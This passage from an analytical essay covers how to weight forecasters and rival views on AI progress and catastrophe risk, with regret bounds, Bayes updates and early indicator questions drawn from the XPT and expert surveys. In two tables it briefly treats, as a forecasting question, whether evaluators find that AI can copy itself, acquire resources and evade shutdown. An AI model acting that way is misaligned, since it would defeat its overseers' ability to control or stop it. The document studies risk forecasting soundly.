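Victor's forecast was better than Wendy's, but he gets no credit because he only repeated the average. For the same difference from the average, a forecaster gains most when the crowd is badly wrong. Proxy scores do nearly the opposite by penalizing anyone who disagrees with the crowd. The hypothetical XPT superforecaster from earlier, who gave AI a 30% chance of Olympiad gold, would have had a large positive contribution.

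Budescu and Chen tested the method on 104 yes/no questions from a public forecasting website. They used the 420 people who had answered at least ten, and scored each question with weights based on the others. The results, converted to the 0 to 1 Brier scale, are:

| Pool | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights (about 220 people) | 0.117 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 0.135 |
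| Equal weights, all 420 people | 0.163 |
| Weights based on past scores, top 220 people | 0.199 |
| Weights based on past scores, all 420 people | 0.227 |

Contribution weights improved on equal weights by 28%, and about 60% of that gain came from dropping forecasters rather than from weighting those who remained. The method also beat equal weights on 71 of 90 newer questions, using only results available at the time, and reduced the average Brier score from 0.164 to 0.121. This second test is more convincing because it matches how an analyst would use the weights.

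The poor results for past scores are hard to believe. Budescu and Chen's scores run from 0 to 100, and someone who always says 50% gets 75. If the weights were proportional to those scores, most people would get similar weights, and the pool should have done about as well as the equally weighted one. In addition, Himmelstein and colleagues found that weights based on past scores helped. The comparison is therefore good evidence for contribution weights but weak evidence against ordinary accuracy weights.

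Budescu and Chen then analyzed professional forecasts of European inflation and economic growth from 1999 to 2011. Contribution weights raised the pool's score for inflation from 57.9 to 61.0 out of 100. A simple average of the six top contributors scored 62.6, although the researchers chose six after trying many group sizes on the same data. Weights can't help when nobody on a panel knows much, as with the growth forecasts, where both equal weights and contribution weights did worse than giving every range of outcomes the same probability, which scores about 57.

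About 41% of the economists had positive contributions on only one of the two subjects. This is a reason not to use contributions on elections or oil prices to weight people's forecasts about AI. But contributions measured only on AI questions, like accuracy scores, reward optimism as well as knowledge while progress is fast.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In the late 1960s, the economists John Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to weight forecasts to minimize the variance of the combined forecast's error. McAndrew and colleagues trace much of the later work on weighting to them. Yet simple averages often do as well as such weights or better, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle.

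Two forecasters are enough to explain most of it. Suppose their errors average out to zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5. If the better forecaster gets weight *w*, the variance of the combined error is

*w*² + 1.44(1 − *w*)² + 1.2*w*(1 − *w*)

= 0.87 + 1.24(*w* − 0.68)²

The ideal weight is 0.68, which gives a variance of 0.87, compared with 0.91 for equal weights. So even an analyst who knows the ideal weights exactly would reduce the variance by only about 4%.

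In practice the analyst has to estimate the weight from past errors, and an estimate that is off by more than 0.18 in either direction does worse than equal weights. Estimating the weight by regression on *n* past questions adds roughly 0.87/*n* to the expected variance. With ten questions, that adds 0.09, more than twice the 0.04 that perfect weights would remove. The analyst needs about 22 questions for estimated weights to do as well as equal weights.

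Yes/no questions are much worse, because the analyst never sees a forecaster's true error. If the event happens, a forecast of 60% looks 40 points too low even if 60% was exactly right. If the two forecasters are typically off by 10 and 12 percentage points and the true chances are near 50%, breaking even takes about 660 independent questions.

Larger panels have more weights to estimate, and the expected loss of accuracy from estimating them grows roughly in proportion. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* (Huang, Broomell and Golman) cites a proof by Davis-Stober and colleagues that equal weights give less variable estimates than weights from an ordinary regression. An analyst can compromise by keeping a small group and weighting its members equally, which requires judging only who belongs in the group.

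Weighting helps more when forecasters differ a lot. If the second forecaster's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1.2, the ideal weight on the first would be 1. The variance would fall from 1.75 with equal weights to 1.00, a gain large enough to remain even if the weights were estimated roughly. This fits results from real tournaments, where removing or discounting weak forecasters brought most of the benefit.

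### Exponential weights

Exponential weights change after every resolved question. Everyone starts with the same weight, and each person's weight then shrinks according to their total loss so far:

weight ∝ e^(−*η* × total loss)

The loss can be the Brier score, and *η* sets how fast the weights respond to it. If *η* is 1, a Brier score of 0.04 multiplies a forecaster's weight by 0.96, and a score of 0.36 multiplies it by 0.70. The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Setting *η* to zero gives equal weights, and a large enough value means following the forecaster with the best record so far, as *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017) notes about a similar formula.

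The attraction of exponential weights is a guarantee that holds whatever happens. Computer scientists define regret as the pool's loss minus the loss of whichever forecaster turns out to have been best. With *N* forecasters, *n* questions and losses between 0 and 1, a suitable choice of *η* guarantees that

average regret ≤ √(ln *N* / (2*n*))

The proof tracks the sum of everyone's weights before rescaling, which starts at *N*. If *L* is the best forecaster's total loss, the sum can never fall below that person's own weight, e^(−*ηL*). But whenever the pool suffers a loss of *ℓ*, the sum shrinks at least to e^(−*ηℓ* + *η*²/8) times its previous size. If *P* is the pool's total loss, combining the two facts gives

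*P* − *L* ≤ (ln *N*)/*η* + *nη*/8

The right-hand side is smallest when *η* = √(8 ln *N* / *n*). Dividing by *n* then gives the guarantee.

With 100 forecasters, the bound on average regret depends heavily on the number of questions:

| Resolved questions | Bound on average regret |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 38 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |

After 1,000 questions, the pool is guaranteed to score nearly as well as the best of the 100 forecasters. After four questions, the guarantee is worthless, because answering 50% every time gives a loss of at most 0.25 per question. Almost nothing is guaranteed even after 38 questions, the number that had resolved in the XPT by mid-2025. For the Brier score, setting *η* to ½ gives a tighter bound of 2 ln *N* / *n*, which is 0.009 after 1,000 questions but still 0.24 after 38.

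The guarantee doesn't require the questions to be independent, which suits questions about AI, but it only compares the pool with the best forecaster on the same questions, who may forecast poorly on the next set. Suppose two equally skilled forecasters typically differ by 10 percentage points on 38 questions, and the luck on any two questions has a correlation of 0.2. If *η* is 1, about the value the formula gives for 100 forecasters, one standard deviation of luck leaves one of them with six times the other's weight.

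A pool can also match its best member's accuracy and still be much less accurate than a forecast based on all its members' evidence. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (Babichenko and Garber, 2018) gives an example with three independent clues, each of which points to the right answer 75% of the time. One expert sees the first two clues and the other sees the last two. If only the middle clue points to yes, both experts say 50%, although the three clues together imply 25%. If only the middle clue points to no, both again say 50%, but the right forecast is 75%. One of these two cases occurs on 19% of questions, and the analyst cannot tell which from the experts' forecasts, however much past data is available.

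An analyst can provably learn the best possible pool when the experts' evidence overlaps in less awkward ways, but only if the pattern of who sees which evidence stays the same throughout. That is hard to count on over decades of AI research.

### When outcomes arrive late

The guarantee for exponential weights assumes that each question resolves before the next forecast. If a panel answers 100 questions a year and each takes two and a half years to resolve, the analyst learns each outcome 250 questions late. One way to keep a guarantee is to rotate through 250 separate sets of weights. The first set handles questions 1, 251, 501 and so on, and the second handles questions 2, 252, 502 and so on. The analyst then always learns the outcome of a set's last question before using that set again.

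But over ten years and 1,000 questions, each set learns from only four. The bound on average regret is therefore 0.76 instead of 0.05. In general, if outcomes arrive *D* questions late, the bound becomes

average regret ≤ √(*D* ln *N* / (2*n*))

This bound depends on how many times the panel can forecast, see the outcomes and forecast again. Asking more questions each year doesn't improve it, because that raises *D* and *n* in the same proportion. With a 14-year delay, forecasters on a panel that began in 2026 would still have equal weights in 2040.

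This bound is a worst case, and real panels will probably do better. If skill is stable, 250 resolved questions provide a lot of information about who forecasts well, even if they all resolve at once. But the bound must also hold when the best forecasters in one period become the worst in the next, which could happen with AI if progress stalls.

Exponential weights can also favor the wrong forecaster when some outcomes arrive before others. In the earlier example of events due by 2040, Iris's forecasts were right, but Jack had scored better on all ten questions that had resolved by the end of 2030. With *η* at 1, Jack would then have about 15 times Iris's weight, and his forecasts would influence the pool's for another decade before the other outcomes corrected the weights. An analyst can avoid this by grouping questions with the same deadline and updating the weights only after that deadline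 has passed.

### Shrinking weights toward equality

An analyst with a short record can use a compromise between equal weights and performance weights. In the example of two forecasters with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, equal weights and performance weights did equally well after about 22 questions, with an expected variance of 0.91. A weight halfway between the two would lower this to about 0.89, because it keeps half of the adjustment for the real difference in skill while cutting the variance of the estimation error by three-quarters.

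The reliability of the scores gives a reasonable guide to how far to move. If *R* is the reliability and *N* is the number of forecasters, then

final weight = *R* × performance weight + (1 − *R*) / *N*

The rule gives full performance weights when *R* is 1 and equal weights when *R* is 0. It is a heuristic, because reliability measures how well scores reveal skill, not how much each forecaster improves the pool. But an analyst can apply it without estimating how forecasters' errors are correlated.

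Suppose three people have answered the same questions, and the analyst sets performance weights in inverse proportion to their average Brier scores. The middle column uses the reliability of 0.16 estimated earlier for 38 AI questions whose outcomes depend on many of the same chance events. The second-to-last column uses the reliability of 0.75 that the Good Judgment Project reached with about 21 questions.

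| | Average Brier score | Equal weight | Weight if *R* = 0.16 | Weight if *R* = 0.75 | Full performance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 0.10 | 33% | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Yasmin | 0.15 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Zoe | 0.30 | 33% | 31% | 21% | 17% |

Suppose Xavier gives a 60% chance that an AI system will reach some milestone by 2035, Yasmin 30% and Zoe 10%. Equal weights give 33%, and full performance weights give 42%. With a reliability *R* of 0.16, the pooled forecast is 35%, so Xavier's better record barely changes it. With a reliability of 0.75, it is 40%. Both reliabilities are for short-range questions, so for a milestone in 2035 the analyst should use a lower *R* than one based on the record alone.

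If some forecasters have much longer records than others, the analyst can shrink each person's score toward the group average before using it to calculate weights. A newcomer with no resolved forecasts then counts as an average member of the panel. If the panel contains camps of very different sizes, shrinking toward equal weights for camps makes more sense than for individuals.

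## Weighting rival views of AI by questions that settle early

An analyst can weight the views forecasters hold instead of the forecasters themselves. Suppose one view is that AI progress will keep speeding up, and another is that it will soon slow down. If the two views imply different chances of some event happening by 2030, the outcome is evidence about which view is right, and the analyst can use it to weight each view's forecasts for 2050. A question about such an event is an early indicator question.

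Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the outcome under that view

Suppose two views start with equal weight, and the chance of some event is 60% under the first and 20% under the second. If the event happens, the odds become 3 to 1 for the first view, which gets 75% of the weight. If it doesn't, the odds become 40 to 80, and the first view's weight drops to 33%. Each time a question resolves, the analyst multiplies the current odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome under the first view divided by its probability under the second.

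This is exponential weighting with the log score as the loss and *η* set to 1, because e^(−log score) is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

### Four AI results from the XPT

Based on the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, domain experts in the XPT gave the four AI outcomes that had resolved by mid-2025 about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view. Someone who started with equal weights would then give that view a weight of 98%.

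But the multiplication is valid only if the questions are independent, and the same improvements in language models lay behind all four results. Strictly, Bayes' rule needs the probability that each group gave to all four outcomes happening together, which the tournament didn't ask for. A simple fix is to raise the combined ratio to a power:

discounted ratio = ratio^(effective number of questions / number of questions)

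If all four count as a single question, the power is one quarter and the ratio falls to 2.8.

| Correlation between questions | Effective number | Ratio for the experts' view | Weight from an equal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 14 to 1 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.3 to 1 | 84% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |

This is a rule of thumb, but another approach gives a similar answer for the last row. If the four outcomes always happened together, the chance of all four would equal the chance of any one of them. Each group's lowest figure, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, then gives a ratio of 3.7 to 1.

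The ratio of 65 to 1 is probably too high even if the questions are independent. The three benchmark probabilities seem to be the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, which always favors the more optimistic group. Someone certain that AI would get a perfect score on MATH would have given "at least the actual score" a 100% chance, despite being wrong. Bayes' rule uses the probability each group gave to scores close to the actual one. If both groups' benchmark forecasts were bell curves of the same width, the ratio for all four questions would be about 21 to 1.

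The choice of questions matters more than any of these corrections. Suppose, using a made-up figure, that the XPT's climate technology questions, on which the experts did worse, favored the superforecasters by 3 to 1. If AI counts as one question and climate technology as another, the two groups come out about even. An analyst who thinks the experts understood AI better has a reason to leave the climate questions out, while one who suspects they were simply optimistic about technology has a reason to keep them. Analysts should therefore choose the questions before they know the outcomes, which is no longer possible for these.

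A group's average forecast can also combine different theories. Suppose half of a group gives each of four outcomes an 18% chance and the other half gives each 2%. The group's average is 10%, which implies a 0.01% chance of all four if they are independent. Calculating the chance for each half separately and then averaging gives 0.05%, five times as much. So if all four happen, the group deserves more credit than its averages suggest, nearly all of it for the first half. It would be better to separate the theories within each group before weighting them.

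However much the 65 to 1 ratio should be discounted, it is also evidence only against what superforecasters believed in 2022. They have since become much less skeptical about AI progress.

How much the discount matters depends on the forecast. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert in the XPT gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 2%. Weighting the two equally gives 7%. Weighting the experts 2.8 to 1 gives a little over 9%, and 65 to 1 gives nearly 12%. But the benchmarks tested beliefs about how fast AI would improve, and someone can be right about that and wrong about whether it leads to catastrophe.

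### Conditional trees

An analyst who wants to weight views about catastrophe therefore needs early questions that bear on catastrophe. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe a way to find them. They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each:

1. The interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.
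2. They listed events that might happen by 2030, each at least 10% likely, that would greatly raise this estimate.
3. They chose the best one, made it more specific and said what their estimate would be if it happened.
4. They assumed that it had happened and repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070.

The result is a tree in which each event changes the chance of the final outcome. The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. A smaller set of questions then went into a longer survey, and 11 experts also completed part of it.

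To compare questions, the researchers measured each one's expected effect on a person's beliefs. If *b* is the person's current estimate and *a* is what it would become, the size of the change is

*D* = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

The question's value of information is the average of *D* for a yes and *D* for a no, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. Dividing this by the value of learning whether AI will cause extinction, which is the largest possible value, gives a percentage. An event that would completely change someone's mind therefore usually scores low if they think it almost certainly won't happen.

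For example, one superforecaster saw a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from their money, the vote, the internet or other essentials. If that happened, the forecaster would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question's value is 0.0020 out of a maximum of 0.0079, so it scores 25%.

That question had the highest average among those due by 2030, at 3.6%, but the average would be about 0.5% without that same person.

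On average, the interview questions due by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The comparison somewhat favors the interview questions, because the researchers selected many of them after the same superforecasters rated them highly in the first round, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. Still, the most informative popular question scored only 0.28%, so an organizer who relies on popular questions will probably learn little about long-term risk.

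The experts found the later questions much more useful. Questions due between 2040 and 2070 scored an average of 5.9%, compared with 0.6% for those due by 2030. Only four to six experts answered each question, but the difference was statistically significant. If the difference is real, most of what would change these experts' minds will come after an analyst needs the weights.

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests an easier exercise that needs no interviews, in which you fill in someone else's chain of questions with your own probabilities. If the result is close to your own estimate, the two of you probably disagree about how likely the steps are. Otherwise, your estimate depends on something that their chain leaves out.

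### Skeptics and worriers look for a deciding question

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

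Over eight weeks the participants read each other's arguments, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarize the other side's position. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could state the other's case well, but the median estimates moved only from 25% to 20% among the concerned and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, rather than because of the skeptics' arguments.

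The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions, nearly all due by 2030, and everyone forecast the most promising ones. These are median answers for five of them:

| By 2030 | Chance: concerned | Risk if yes / no: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Risk if yes / no: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
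| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives AI extinction a chance of 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

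(Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row needn't fit together exactly.)

For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably seen new evidence, but it gives an outsider little help in deciding which group to trust. The concerned group's other most important questions were about war and whether researchers could keep AI under control. The skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and visible misbehavior by AI. Economic growth, a favorite topic in public debate, made no difference to the median person in either group.

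The best question for narrowing the gap was the one about evaluators, which named METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a skeptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. Yael would go up to 30.5% if evaluators found these abilities and down to 19.4% if they didn't. Blake would stay at about 0.2% either way. The gap of 22.7 points would therefore grow to about 30 or shrink to about 19. Allowing for how likely the pair thought each result was, the researchers expected the gap to shrink by about 5%, to 21.5 points. (Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7. The published figure seems to come from applying a percentage measured on a logarithmic scale.)

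Even that small narrowing depends on whose forecast of the evaluators' findings is right. Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance that the evaluators would find these abilities. Weighted by that chance, Yael's two possible later estimates average 22.9%, the same as the starting estimate. This is true of anyone whose beliefs are consistent, because a person who expected to become less worried should already be less worried. Blake gave only a 15% chance, and by that forecast Yael would end up about 1.8 points lower on average. A question can close a large gap only if the two sides strongly disagree about its answer and at least one of them would change their mind a lot.

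For the same reason, a question can widen the gap between rival views. Riley, a concerned participant, would have gone from 30% to 34% if the five safety researchers didn't change their minds, and Claire, a skeptic, was almost certain that they wouldn't.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why the questions made so little difference. Much of the relevant evidence will come in the 70 years between 2030 and 2100. The skeptics also couldn't expect to raise their probabilities much, because someone who starts at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%. The two groups may have imagined different events behind the same answer, with the concerned picturing an AI that defies a government and the skeptics a minor incident that technically counts. There may also be better questions that nobody thought of.

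Several results together could change forecasts more than one result alone, but the project didn't ask about combinations. McCaslin and colleagues did ask seven superforecasters about a combination of four questions, two of them running to 2050. If all four turned out badly, the superforecasters' average estimate of the probability of extinction would rise from 0.9% to about 10%. That is still well below the 17% that the concerned experts in the same study gave at the start.

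### A condition that closed most of a gap

A narrower disagreement may be easier to settle. In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight experts in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. It asked how likely the pace of AI progress was to triple before 2029, meaning that a two-year period would bring as much improvement as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting both greater computing power and better algorithms. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

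The researchers then asked both groups to assume that by 2027 AI would do better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The groups' medians became 20.5% and 18%, closing about four-fifths of the gap. But an early indicator is useful only if its outcome is uncertain, and both groups said that AI beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long problems would tell them little because many already expected it.

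Nearly all of the movement came from the superforecasters. This suggests that they had doubted AI would become that good at research more than they doubted what would follow if it did. But these are medians from 18 people, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts also assume that AI passes the test, so they don't show how far apart the groups would be if it failed.

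The survey also asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of global energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such events however fast AI improved.

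### Questions due by 2030

These questions will all resolve by the end of 2030. The last two columns show how much each answer would favor one group's view over the other's:

| By 2030 | Domain experts or concerned | Superforecasters or skeptics | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists (XPT) | 9% | 1% | 9 to 1 for experts | 1.1 to 1 for superforecasters |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 to 1 for concerned | 1.3 to 1 for skeptics |
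| The computing power needed for a leading benchmark result falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 7.5 to 1 for concerned | 1.2 to 1 for skeptics |
| The US requires tests of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 for concerned | 4.5 to 1 for skeptics |

The first three questions would provide strong evidence if they resolved yes, but both groups thought they would probably resolve no. A no on the AGI question would move two equally weighted views only to 52% and 48%. A skeptic could be right about all three and gain very little weight.

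Only the question about testing would provide strong evidence either way, yet the median person in each group said the answer wouldn't change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe at all. The question tests understanding of American politics, which may be unrelated to understanding of the dangers of AI. A good early indicator needs rival forecasts that are far apart and a clear link to the long-range disagreement, and few of the questions researchers have tried so far have both.

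The XPT also includes questions that resolve in 2030 about American spending on computer research, labor force participation in rich countries, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. The answers may be better evidence of whether AI is changing the economy than one philosopher's opinion. Its questions about hydrogen, carbon capture, and solar and wind power also resolve in 2030 and will give analysts another chance to distinguish expertise in AI from general optimism about technology.

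LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks could help distinguish between its three groups of forecasters. If AI succeeds at 80% of such tasks by the end of 2028, the superforecasters, who gave the earliest median date, will gain weight relative to both the experts and the public.

But LEAP's experts and superforecasters now agree about the longer term. In spring 2026, the experts on average gave AI a 24% chance of being as important as agriculture by 2040 and an 11% chance of being even more important, comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute reports figures of 23% and 8.5% for the superforecasters. Choosing between these groups hardly affects a forecast for 2040, so it would be more useful to find questions on which both groups' forecasts differ from the AI Futures Project's.

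The end of 2027 will provide one such test. The funder treated the AI Futures Project's chance of very advanced AI before 2028 as 50% and the LEAP panel's as 4%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the odds shift by about 1.9 to 1 toward the panel. This would reduce the AI Futures Project's weight from 50% to 34% for a funder who began with equal weights, or from 10% to 5.5% for one who began more skeptical of it. If it has arrived, the evidence for the AI Futures Project will be much stronger, but too late to help the funder prepare. Questions that test AI's abilities a year earlier would be more useful, provided that both groups commit to forecasts in advance.

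### Views that agree until 2030

If two views imply the same probability for every early question, each likelihood ratio is 1 and the weights never change. This may be common in disagreements about AI risk. The concerned and skeptical groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Someone who expects this in 2100 and someone who expects it in 2450 might make identical forecasts for 2030.

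The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much anyone should trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030. Part of the answer depends on which views the analyst includes. Suppose there are three, and the early results turn out to be four times as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow:

| View | Starting weight | Weight after the early results | Chance that AI transforms the economy by 2045 |
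|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Fast until 2030, then a plateau | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Fast throughout | 25% | 40% | 80% |

The pooled chance of a transformed economy rises from 25% to 37%. The two fast views still have equal weights, because no result before 2030 can distinguish them. If the analyst had never considered a plateau and had given its weight to continued fast progress, the same results would have produced a forecast of 65%.
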